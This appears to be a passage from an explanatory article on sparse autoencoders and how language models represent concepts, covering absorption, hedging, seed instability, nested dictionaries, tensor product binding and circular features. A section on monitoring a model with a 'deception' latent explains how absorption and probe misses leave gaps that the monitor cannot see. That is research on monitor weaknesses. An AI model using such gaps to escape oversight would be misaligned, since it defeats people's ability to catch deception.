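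Any correlation between two concepts, not just a hierarchical one, can cause hedging if only one of them has a latent. If the concepts rarely occur together, the SAE mixes a negative amount of the missing concept into that latent. To measure hedging in language models, the team added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. The old latents then lost parts of the new concepts, as expected if they had been hedging. The effect was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size tested. Shrinking the dictionary to avoid absorption therefore increases hedging.

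### Is there a right set of units?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs come close to finding a unique and complete list of features that do not divide further, similar to the list of chemical elements.

They tested completeness by moving latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If the smaller SAE's reconstruction improved, the new latent had added information the SAE lacked. If it got worse, the latent had duplicated information the SAE already represented. They found many latents of both kinds. For example, an SAE for GPT-2 with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure" that resembled nothing in an SAE half the size.

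A second SAE, trained on the dictionary of the first to see whether its latents divide further, described 49,152 directions using 2,304 more basic ones, about four at a time. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Absorption predicts the last of these, since a latent for a word takes over the word's first letter along with everything else that is always true of it. These breakdowns leave out a good deal, because the second SAE accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions.

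The setting of the penalty also affects the units. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider k fruits that are present together, each represented by a shared "fruit" direction plus an individual part of length α. Here the penalty λ applies to the number of active latents. A latent for each fruit costs λk and leaves no error. A single "fruit" latent costs λ and leaves an error of α²k, so it is cheaper once λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). For two fruits with α = 0.5, the switch comes at λ = 0.5. If these were the only two options, a researcher who chose 0.4 would find apples and pears, and one who chose 0.6 would find fruit, in the same model. (Zhang's team calls this absorption too, although here the general latent replaces the specific ones.)

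SAEs trained with the same settings but different random seeds can differ widely. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B and found that only 30 per cent of the latents were shared. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be taken as a list of what the model really uses.

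### Would more data help?

These dictionaries might just be undertrained. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. They counted a latent as recovered only if its encoder and decoder directions both closely matched those of a single reference latent. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents recovered rose from 2 per cent at 5 million tokens to 17 per cent at 25 million and 29 per cent at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with the smaller training sets, so two SAEs can reconstruct activations about equally well using largely different latents.

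Training on more data made the latents more reproducible but did not systematically reduce absorption. SAEs trained on less data often had less absorption than the reference. This fits the explanation above. Absorption lowers the loss, so bringing an SAE closer to the lowest possible loss should not remove its exceptions.

The disagreement between seeds may matter less than it seems. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) used different seeds to train 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on the same GPT-2 activations. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75 per cent of the other runs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, but it comes from a smaller model and dictionary, and the test compares only decoder directions. About half of the latents recurred in at least 95 per cent of runs, and about a tenth recurred in 5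 per cent or fewer.

The unstable latents fired less often and mostly responded to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. Removing them did little damage to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many of them as of the stable latents. Their directions lay mainly in a lower-dimensional subspace that was similar from run to run. For example, if several features lie in one plane, one SAE may describe it with north and east axes and another with north-east and south-east axes. Both SAEs have then found the same plane, even though none of their latents match. When the team built artificial data with 20 features in a shared plane and 80 outside it, the 80 recurred almost every time and the 20 only about a quarter of the time.

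This is a good answer to the objection that unstable latents are noise, although Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that it explains every unstable latent. It also suggests a fix, in which they pooled latents from several runs, kept those most likely to recur, and trained briefly starting from those. The resulting SAE was more stable and reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one.

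But a latent can recur in every run and still have exceptions. SAEs with the ordinary penalty were by far the most stable type in this study, with under 1 per cent of latents unstable, yet Chanin and colleagues found absorption in SAEs of that type too. If leaving out "short" lowers the loss, training is likely to produce the same omission with every seed.

### Nested and tree-shaped dictionaries

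Fixing absorption requires changing the training objective. A Matryoshka SAE has several nested dictionaries. In the version that Bussmann and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B, the first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct each activation on their own, as did the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. If the innermost dictionary contains the S latent but not the "short" latent, leaving the S latent inactive on "short" increases that dictionary's reconstruction error, because none of its other latents would supply the S.

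The absorption rate fell from 0.49 to 0.05, and the average number of latents needed for each letter fell from three to one. However, the SAE explained 70 per cent of the variation in the activations instead of 72, and training took about 50 per cent longer. For most purposes the improvement outweighs these drawbacks. The inner dictionaries are small, though, so they suffer from hedging. *Feature Hedging* proposes giving them less weight in the loss. Hedging adds some "short" to what the S latent reads and absorption subtracts some, so with the right weight the two errors partly cancel. In an artificial example they cancelled almost completely. On Gemma-2-2B, a moderate reduction in weight improved several scores, but both errors remained. Nesting also does not guarantee that runs with different seeds will produce the same latents, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse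 Autoencoders* (2025) points out.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. It assigns each specific latent to a more general parent and lets it fire only when the parent does. During training, it periodically moves unused latents to parents that need more of them. In tests on GPT-2, Tree SAEs roughly matched Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting and reconstructed activations more accurately. They also had many more latents that never fired, and some of the parents and children were unrelated. Firing together is weak evidence that two latents are related. In one of these SAEs, a latent for times such as "today" and "morning" was faintly active whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" fired.

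A tree also gives each latent only one parent, but "short" starts with S, is an adjective and describes size. If the SAE places "short" under size, the rule keeps the size latent active but doesn't stop the "short" latent from absorbing the starts-with-S feature.

### Relying on a latent for deception

Chanin and colleagues warn that absorption matters most when someone needs a latent to catch every case of something like bias or deception. Suppose a company monitors a model with a latent labelled "deception", and the dictionary also has latents for phishing emails and fake invoices. Both are always deceptive, so by the argument above the SAE can reduce the penalty by keeping the "deception" latent inactive on them, and the company would miss both. Latents are usually labelled from the passages that activate them most strongly, which would not reveal the problem because those passages would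 all be deceptive.

These experiments have not shown that a real deception latent has such gaps, and deception is a much less clearly defined category than words beginning with S. For example, if some phishing emails in the training text were examples in a security course, the absorption might be only partial, and the general latent would fire weakly instead of not at all. Absorption also increases sparsity most for common subtypes that have their own latents. A rare or new kind of deception is less likely to have one, so absorption gives no particular reason to expect the general latent to miss it.

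When the alarm doesn't fire, that is therefore only weak evidence of honesty, even if the alarm is reliable when it does fire. For the same reason, removing the latent might not make the model more honest, since the "phishing" latent would still supply the deception direction.

A researcher could try to close the gaps by also watching every other latent that points partly towards deception, but the "short" latent suggests these would be hard to pick out by eye. The cosine between its direction and the S probe was only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match, but it fired about five times as strongly as the S latent normally would, which made up for the weak alignment. The safest method would be to add up every latent's contribution along the deception direction. But that is nearly the same as applying a linear probe to the activation, and the researcher would first need a good collection of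 labelled examples of deception to train the probe.

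## Concepts in new combinations: a synthetic test and sentences with roles

A linear probe for deception would avoid the gaps that absorption leaves in a latent, but some concepts never appear together in its training examples. If none of the deceptive examples was a legal contract, for instance, whether the probe works on contracts depends on how the network stores several concepts at once.

### Linearly represented but not linearly readable

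The earlier example network stores French, cooking and sarcasm as three directions 120 degrees apart in two dimensions. A French recipe has the activation (0.5, 0.87), and measuring its length along each direction puts both French and cooking at half strength. Someone who knows the three directions, and knows that no text contains more than two of the concepts, can instead search for non-negative strengths that make the scaled directions add up to the activation. The only solution is 1 for French, 1 for cooking and 0 for sarcasm.

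The network represents the concepts linearly, since the activation is a sum of their vectors, but no weighted sum of the activation's entries can always recover them. A perfect French probe would output 1 for pure French and 0 for pure cooking and pure sarcasm, so its three outputs would add up to 1. But the three vectors add up to zero, so the three outputs must also add up to zero for any weights.

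Compressed sensing is the mathematics of recovering a long list of mostly zero values from a shorter list of sums. If at most k of m possible concepts are active at once, a search can recover them from about k log(m/k) dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that linear readings need at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions, and that about k² log m are enough.

The square comes from interference. A linear reading of one concept picks up a little from each of the k active ones. To keep the total error below ε even when all these contributions have the same sign, each overlap must stay below ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so d has to be at least about k²/ε². A search avoids this requirement because it adjusts all the strengths together. Once it has attributed part of the activation to cooking, that part no longer distorts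 the reading for French.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies these formulas to a million concepts of which 100 are active. A search needs about 920 dimensions, and linear readings need about 20,000. Many language models have around 4,096, enough for the search but far too few for linear readings. These figures are rough because the calculation sets the formulas' unknown constants to 1. In the paper's experiments, the search needed about twice as many dimensions as the formula gives, which would raise 920 to about 1,840.

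The 20,000 is also what is needed to guarantee that every concept can be read in every combination, and a single probe can do well with much less. Suppose the directions are random, there are 4,096 dimensions, and 100 concepts are active at strength 1. The interference on an absent concept then averages zero, with a typical size of √(100/4,096), or about 0.16. A probe with its threshold at 0.5 would give a false alarm on about 7 texts in 10,000. That is excellent for one concept, but across a million concepts it means nearly 700 false alarms per text, compared with 100 true detections.

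An SAE's encoder adds a bias and a ReLU to the weighted sum, but *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that this barely helps. Bricken and colleagues chose a simple encoder partly because the model's own neurons read the residual stream in much the same way. That similarity may suggest that a model could never use concepts packed this tightly, but a transformer has dozens of layers and might sort out the interference over several of them.

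### A probe that has never met sarcastic French

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect French, using French texts about cooking and sarcastic English texts about cooking. A probe with weights (1, 0.58) outputs 1 for French, 0 for cooking and −1 for sarcasm. It classifies every training text correctly, because its output equals the strength of French on the French texts and is never above zero on the sarcastic English ones.

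On a sarcastic French text, however, the probe's reading is the strength of French minus the strength of sarcasm. If both are at full strength, the reading is 0 and the probe detects no French. If the strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a probe with a threshold of 0.5 misses three quarters of the sarcastic texts in which French is above 0.5. Barin-Pacela and colleagues analyze a more general version of this geometry and show that all the errors are misses. In a safety monitor, misses are worse than false alarms, and these misses don't show up in training, where the probe scores perfectly.

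They then tried the same thing at a larger scale, with artificial activations built from up to 10,000 known concepts. In most runs, each example had ten active concepts with random strengths, and a random matrix mixed them into fewer dimensions (47 for 100 concepts, for instance). The task was to tell whether one target concept was above half strength. When the target was active, the other active concepts came from one half of the list in training and from the other half in the test. Every concept had appeared in training, so only the pairings with the target were new.

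The team compared sparse coding with linear probes and several types of SAE. Sparse coding searches for the best strengths separately for each activation. Their search algorithm, FISTA, starts with all strengths at zero. At each of a hundred or more steps, it compares the rebuilt copy with the activation, adjusts every strength to reduce the error, and shrinks them all slightly towards zero. It minimises essentially the same loss as an SAE. But an SAE learns one encoder in advance and applies it in a single step to every activation, so the encoder can come to depend on which concepts appeared together in training.

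With the true dictionary, the search gave the right answer on about 97 per cent of the new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. The activations therefore contained the information, but the SAEs recovered it badly. The team matched each latent to a true concept and measured the correlation between their strengths. For most SAEs, this correlation levelled off between 0.2 and 0.5, and more training data did not help. With 100 concepts, a classifier trained on SAE latents did worse on the new combinations than one trained directly on the activations. A version of sparse coding that learned its own dictionary reached a correlation of about 0.98 on familiar combinations after only 1,000 examples. On the new combinations, its accuracy was 88 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the linear probe.

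The SAEs failed mainly because the directions in their dictionaries were wrong, rather than because of their one-step encoders. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with the search, it made little difference for most SAE types. With 5,000 concepts, the average cosine between learned and true directions was only about 0.2 to 0.35, and the dictionaries learned by sparse coding were no better. At that size, the ordinary ReLU SAE activated about 120 latents per example when ten concepts were present, and only about one of the 120 was correct.

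These tests are probably harsher than real use. The sparsity penalty in the ReLU SAEs was so weak that about 90 per cent of their latents were active at once in small runs. In a typical SAE for a language model, a few hundred are active out of many thousands or millions. The Top-k SAE, which directly limits how many latents are active, did much better with 100 concepts. Its directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and a search using its dictionary reached a correlation of 0.87 on new combinations. This advantage disappeared at 5,000 concepts. The artificial concepts were also about equally common, whereas language has some frequent concepts that an SAE can learn first.

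The comparison on real models was limited to ordinary classification tasks, such as identifying the topic of a news story or the profession in a biography. Across eight datasets, sparse coding averaged 92.38 per cent on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, against 92.21 for both the SAE and a probe on the raw activations. That difference is no larger than the variation between runs. On Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8 per cent, the SAE 94.6 and the raw probe 95.6. Sparse coding beat the SAE on all eight datasets for this model, which is reasonable evidence that the method works at a realistic size (16,384 directions).

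None of these datasets has a held-out combination of concepts, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark of natural text that does. The failure on new pairs has therefore been shown only on artificial data so far. One could test it on language by taking a language model trained on plenty of sarcastic French, removing all sarcastic French from the SAE's training text, and checking whether the SAE's latents for French and for sarcasm still fire on it.

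### When should an SAE find the true features?

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, solved a simplified SAE exactly. It has no biases and no sparsity penalty, its encoder and decoder share the same directions, and the features form opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. In this setting the true directions do minimise the reconstruction error. But if x is the list of true strengths and the columns of W are the directions, the SAE's readings are

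z = ReLU(WᵀWx)

These are the same crude readings that put the French recipe at half strength. In one of their examples, three features at 120 degrees to each other have strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, but the SAE's readings are 0.3, 0 and 0.

The encoder causes only part of that loss. Because the three vectors sum to zero, raising all three strengths by the same amount leaves the activation unchanged, so no method could tell strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 from strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The encoder adds to the loss by turning 0.4 and 0.2 into 0.3 and 0.

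Interference can also change which feature looks most important. Cui and colleagues give the example of two features that point in opposite directions, with strengths of 1.0 and 0.8. They partly cancel, leaving a reading of 0.2, so an unrelated feature at 0.5 appears to be the strongest of the three.

Cui and colleagues prove that the readings are exact and the solution is unique when features are so rare that almost every input contains at most one. Text is far from meeting this condition. In a model with thousands of dimensions, however, two features usually overlap by far less than a half, so they interfere with each other less than in these examples.

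Their remedy is to give less weight in the SAE's reconstruction loss to dimensions of the activation in which many features interfere, instead of weighting all dimensions equally. Nobody knows which dimensions those are in a real model, so they use variance as a stand-in and treat high-variance dimensions as cleaner. They tested the idea on Pythia-160M by having one language model describe each latent and another use the description to predict when the latent would fire. Average accuracy over the twelve layers rose from about 76 to about 80 per cent. The latents became easier to describe, which is useful, but they don't necessarily match more of the model's true features.

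*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* is more optimistic about dictionaries. Besides its uniqueness result, it proves that if activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, a dictionary too small to hold all the features should still contain the most common ones, and should add rarer ones as it grows. For this to hold, for any two features, each must sometimes appear without the other. The paper gives the example of someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day. A tiny vocabulary might have a single word, "sidewalktree", for both. But describing a tree on its own would then take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", so it is better to have separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk".

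The paper tests the theory on two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for tasks such as search. About 70 per cent of the latents in the SAEs with 4,096 had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their latents. Some broad features disappeared as the SAEs grew but came back in the largest ones, which one would not expect from absorption alone.

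This is good evidence that SAE latents are not arbitrary. It is hard to reconcile with Barin-Pacela's results, since their data also contained each concept both with and without the others. The discrepancy may arise because the proof assumes a dictionary with near-minimal loss, which training may not find when thousands of equally rare concepts compete. Agreement between dictionaries also doesn't prove that their directions are right, because two SAEs can make the same mistake.

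### Who bit whom

A different problem arises when the same words fill different roles, as in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". Suppose a model represents a sentence by adding up the vectors for its words. If the vector for "dog" is (1, 2) and the vector for "man" is (3, 1), both sentences come to (4, 3) plus the vector for "bit". Because the two sums are identical, no search can recover from them who did the biting.

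The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a solution in 1990, the tensor product representation. It has vectors for roles as well as for words, and it multiplies each word by its role before adding anything up. The multiplication makes one copy of the word's vector for each entry of the role's vector and scales the copy by that entry. With (1, 1) for the subject and (1, −1) for the object, the sentences come out as follows, leaving out the verb:

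| | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" as subject | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| "man" as object | 3, 1 | −3, −1 |
| **Sum: the dog bit the man** | 4, 3 | −2, 1 |
| "man" as subject | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| "dog" as object | 1, 2 | −1, −2 |
| **Sum: the man bit the dog** | 4, 3 | 2, −1 |

The first half of each sum is the two word vectors added together, so it is the same for both sentences, but the second half differs. Adding the two halves of the first sentence's sum and dividing by two gives its subject, (1, 2), or "dog". Subtracting the second half from the first and dividing by two gives its object, (3, 1), or "man". This step, called unbinding, is linear, and it recovers the words exactly as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

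The sentence is still a sum of vectors, so the assumption that features add holds. But "dog" no longer has one direction. Its vector is (1, 2, 1, 2) as a subject and (1, 2, −1, −2) as an object, and the two are perpendicular.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, looked for this structure in real models. They generated 29,645 sentences of the form "the linguist will see the chef" from 77 occupations and five verbs. They recorded the activation in three language models at the full stop, where information about the sentence tends to accumulate. They fitted a tensor product to these activations by learning a vector for each word and each role, and a matrix to map the result into the model's dimensions. On sentences left out of the fitting, the tensor product accounted for 64 to 74 per cent of the variation in the language models, and for 90 per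 cent or more in three embedding models.

SAE latents can be calculated directly from the fitted vectors, without training an SAE. Each latent detects one word in one role, so there are 159 in all, with 77 for subjects, 77 for objects and 5 for verbs. Each latent was tested on pairs of sentences, only one of which had its word in its role, and was more active on that sentence about 95 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model. For latents from ordinary Top-k SAEs the figure was 73 to 98 per cent, although those SAEs were not given the combinations of word and role and had to learn them.

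The good fit alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because the word vectors had at least 128 entries for only 82 words, enough to give every word-role pair an unrelated vector. Zhang and McCoy's held-out test is more convincing. They removed fourteen pairs from the fitting data, so that "professor", for example, appeared as an object but never as a subject. On sentences containing the missing pairs, the fit still accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation, compared with 97 per cent on other new sentences. That would be hard to explain if "professor" as a subject had nothing in common with "professor" as an object. They ran this held-out test only on embedding models, and it evaluated the fitted tensor product rather than a trained SAE.

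### What roles cost a dictionary

An SAE's dictionary is a list of fixed directions, so it cannot multiply a word by a role. It could instead have a latent for each word-role pair, which would take 200,000 latents for 10,000 words and 20 roles.

The SAE could instead have one latent for each word, with a direction that averages over the roles. In the example, "dog" would become (1, 2, 0, 0) and "man" would become (3, 1, 0, 0). The SAE would then reconstruct both sentences as (4, 3, 0, 0), and the information about who bit whom would be left in the reconstruction error. A researcher reading the latents would find "dog", "man" and "bite" active for both sentences.

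A dictionary of 200,000 latents is feasible, since Anthropic has trained one with 34 million. But Zhang and McCoy call the number of such pairs in natural language "hopelessly large", and they have a point, because roles nest. In "the man who fed the dog that bit the postman", the dog is the object of one clause and the subject of another inside it. If each of 20 roles can contain 20 more, there are 400 roles and 4 million pairs, and another level of nesting gives 80 million pairs. Most of these pairs would be too rare in the training text to get a latent, even though the model could build them from words and roles it has learned well. For the same reason, a dictionary could lack a latent for a harmful plan made of harmless parts.

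Pair latents are also awkward to use. Twenty separate latents would stand for "dog", and nothing in the dictionary would link them, so a researcher who wanted to detect every case where the model represented a dog would have to find all twenty.

### Matching tags

For some facts, language models seem to use a simpler code. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short texts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lived in. They found that the model adds a tag, which they call a binding ID, to the activations of each name and each country. Alice and France get matching tags, as do Bob and Thailand. To answer a question about Bob, the model uses the country whose tag matches his.

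They tested this by swapping the tags. They estimated the difference between the first tag and the second by averaging over many texts, then added it to one country's activation and subtracted it from the other's. In LLaMA-30B, accuracy on questions about the first person fell from 99 per cent to 0, and on the second from 100 to 3, because the model now put each person in the other's city. When they swapped the tags on the names as well, the pairs matched again and accuracy returned to 97 and 99 per cent. Random vectors in place of the tags had almost no effect.

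Since the model adds the tags instead of multiplying them, a dictionary needs latents only for the words and the tags, not for every combination. But an SAE describes one token at a time. At the word "France" it might show a latent for France and one for the first tag, and at "Alice" a latent for Alice and one for the matching tag. Neither description contains the fact that Alice lives in France. To find it, a researcher would have to know what the tags are for and compare them across tokens.

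Models also use methods other than tags. Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model binds the items directly, without tags. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), a study of nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, reports that looking up items by their place in the order works well near the beginning and end of a text but becomes unreliable in the middle. There the models rely more on other signals, such as the identity of the word paired with the item. A monitor that tracked only the tags would therefore do worst in the middle of a long text.

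### Position stored as size

All of these codes represent different information with different directions. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, describe a network that uses size instead. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs) to read up to nine random symbols and then repeat them. A GRU is an older type of network that reads a sequence one token at a time and keeps a single running vector.

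The smallest networks stored each symbol in the same direction wherever it occurred, but at a different scale for each position. Similarly, the two sevens in 0.77 are the same digit, but the first is worth 0.7 and the second 0.07. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network can recover the sequence by peeling off one layer after another.

To test the idea, they tried to replace one symbol in the stored sequence with another. They subtracted the first symbol's vector and added the second's, both scaled for that position. This produced the intended sequence 83 per cent of the time in networks with 48 units and 87 per cent in networks with 64. Edits that assumed a separate set of directions for each position almost never worked in these networks. They worked at least 91 per cent of the time in networks with 512 or more units, so networks with enough units seem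 to use separate directions.

An onion code would mislead anyone who reads a latent's strength as a measure of how strongly a concept is present. It would also make the usual measure of reconstruction nearly useless. Suppose each symbol is stored at a tenth of the scale of the one before. Variance depends on the square of the scale, so the first of three symbols accounts for about 99 per cent of it. An SAE could lose the other two symbols and still explain about 99 per cent of the variance.

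Larger recurrent networks can also hold information that a linear probe recovers poorly. Zhang and McCoy trained GRUs with 256 units to reverse sequences of six symbols. The networks made no errors in testing, but a linear probe identified the first symbol from the stored vector only 59 per cent of the time. The researchers did not find this in the transformers they probed with their template sentences, where linear probes identified the subject, verb and object at least 96 per cent of the time.

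## Days, temperatures and line lengths: concepts laid out on curves

A single direction poorly represents any concept whose values form a cycle. If a model placed the days of the week along one direction, with Monday at 1 and Sunday at 7, these two neighbouring days would be the furthest apart. A circle keeps every day beside its neighbours, but it needs two dimensions. Researchers use the word manifold for a curve or curved surface along which a network lays out a quantity or a cycle.

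### The weekday circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used ordinary SAEs to find circles of this kind in two small language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. One latent cannot reconstruct a circle, and the sparsity penalty discourages using two at once, so they expected an SAE to learn many latents that point in different directions within the same plane. They grouped latents with similar directions, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results along the directions in which they varied most. In one group, the days of the week formed a ring in calendar order, and in another, the months formed a ring.

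The plot alone doesn't establish a two-dimensional feature, since one can plot any two unrelated features against each other. Engels and colleagues count a feature as reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes makes either of these true:

- The coordinates are statistically independent of each other. Their example is the latitude and longitude of places.
- The values split into two groups that never occur together, one of which needs fewer dimensions. This would be true if each breed of dog had its own direction.

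A smooth ring meets neither condition. However the axes are rotated, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, and no straight line touches the ring at more than two points. Real activations never form a perfect ring, so the team scored how close each group came to meeting each condition. They measured how much knowing one coordinate helps predict the other, at the rotation where it helps least, and how many points fit into a narrow band around a line. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the weekdays ranked ninth. The team could interpret few of the other groups, and they do not know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

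### Two days after Monday

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of the 49 possible weekday sums right, and 125 of 144 month sums. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 of the weekday sums right.

They then edited the circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They trained a linear probe to map the activation at the word "Monday" to a point on a circle, with neighboring days about 51 degrees apart. To change Monday to Thursday, they replaced Monday's point with Thursday's and the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a Thursday prompt. Since everything else was an average, the position on the circle must have been enough to determine which day the model started from.

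Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B uses ordinary addition for calendar questions, although the circle suggests that it would add two days by moving two steps around it. For "six months after August", the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they moved the part of the activation that holds the total from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they moved totals from month questions into ordinary sums, totals of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, even though both stand for March.

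Just 28 neurons in layer 18 do most of this addition. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent. At the position where the model adds, probes could not reliably find the circle of days or months until several layers later. So the circle represents the day in the question and later the answer, but the model gets from one to the other by a general method of addition. Feucht and colleagues tested only this model, and others may work differently.

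### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

On a continuous ring, the points between two days should also have a meaning. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, which suggested that the ring might represent continuous time.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found the same shifts but interpreted them differently. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts. In prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", pushing the activation up to halfway towards the next day changed the predicted hour by about a minute at most. A push of the same size along a separate early-to-late direction changed it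 by more than an hour.

Expressing uncertainty between two days didn't produce points between them on the circle either. With "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation moved towards the centre of the circle, staying close to the line from the centre to one day. This is good evidence that the model has seven separate states that happen to be arranged in a circle. It also weakens the case that the weekdays are irreducible, because a line through two of seven exact points misses the other five, so the seven points can be split under the strict definition. But there are only seven weekdays, and a quantity with many values could behave differently.

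### Counting the characters in a line

One such quantity is the length of a line of text. Lines in old emails and computer code often break at a fixed width, and a language model that predicts these breaks has to work out the width from tokens that don't include character counts. In one example, the lines hold up to 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word and its full stop would take ten more characters, so the correct next token is a line break.

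Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, tracks the number of characters in a line. They rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and recorded the activations. When they averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages traced a twisting curve, and capturing 95 per cent of their variation took six dimensions. A linear probe still accounted for 98.5 per cent of the variation in the character count, but this doesn't show that the model stores the count along one direction. A probe can work well on such a curve, just as height alone gives a climber's position on a spiral staircase.

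If the count were stored along a single line, each step would have to be larger than the noise for nearby counts to be told apart, so the vector for 150 would have to be much longer than the vector for 1. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable with vectors of reasonable length.

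The curve also makes the count easy to compare with the line width, which the model stores on a similar curve at the line-break tokens. Each head in an attention module multiplies the vectors of the current token and earlier tokens by learned weights, measures how well the results match, and copies information from the earlier tokens that match best. Gurnee and colleagues found heads whose weights rotate one curve relative to the other.

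Suppose, for simplicity, that both curves are circles and each character advances the position by 2 degrees. A count of 45 is then at 90 degrees, and a line width of 50 is at 100 degrees. An attention head that rotates the count by 10 degrees lines them up, so the match is strongest when five characters are left. The same rotation works for a count of 95 and a width of 100. If both numbers lay along a single direction instead, the match would be their product, which keeps growing as either number grows and has no peak near the end of the line.

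A single head of this kind gives similar outputs whether 5 or 17 characters are left, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. It represents the number of characters left and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, where a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

Removing the six-dimensional subspace did substantial damage only where the next token was a line break, and replacing the activity for a count of 42 characters with the activity for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* reports that, in a small transformer trained on the same kind of task, removing the subspace had no effect early in training but did increasing damage as the curve formed.

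### A circle with two, six or sixty latents

The crosscoder dictionary for Haiku represented the character count with ten latents. For example, one fired at counts between about 35 and 55, and another between about 45 and 65. Two were usually active at once, and together the ten reconstructed the curve closely, with slight kinks.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways for an SAE to represent a curve. In compact capture, a small fixed group of latents provides axes for the whole curve. In shattering, each latent covers its own small stretch, and different stretches share almost no latents. In dilution, the latents cover overlapping stretches, and no small group can rebuild the curve.

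Suppose a model represents the minutes of an hour as points on a circle of radius 1, like a clock face. Two latents can rebuild any point exactly, one for its height and one for its distance to the right. Latents cannot be negative, so the SAE also needs a constant offset that keeps both at zero or above. Six latents, one for every tenth minute, can also rebuild any point exactly. At minute 5, the latents for minutes 0 and 10 both fire at 0.58. With sixty latents, one for each minute, a single active latent is almost enough to rebuild a point.

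| Latents | Active at a typical point | Stretch covered by each | Variation missed | Average total strength | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | the whole hour | none | 2.00 | compact capture |
| 6 | 2 | 20 minutes | none | 1.10 | dilution |
| 60 | 1 | 1 minute | 0.1 per cent | 1.00 | shattering |

The usual penalty is proportional to total activation strength, so it favours many narrow latents over two shared ones if the dictionary is large enough. However, a larger dictionary does not always divide a concept more finely. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes divided Haiku's character count into very similar ranges, although some latents also split by line width.

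### Which of the three do real SAEs use?

Bhalla and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data with known structure. They made 48 shapes of eight kinds, including circles, spheres, spirals and Möbius strips, and placed them in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was a sum of points from a few shapes. They trained Top-k SAEs with 512 latents and varied k, the number of latents allowed to be active at once. Compact capture was best when k was about 4. With a lower k, the shapes were split across unrelated groups of latents, and with a higher k, many redundant latents fired at each point.

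This best setting is specific to the artificial data. In a language model, no single k would suit every token, because one token may involve a yes-or-no feature and a six-dimensional curve, and the next may involve ten other concepts.

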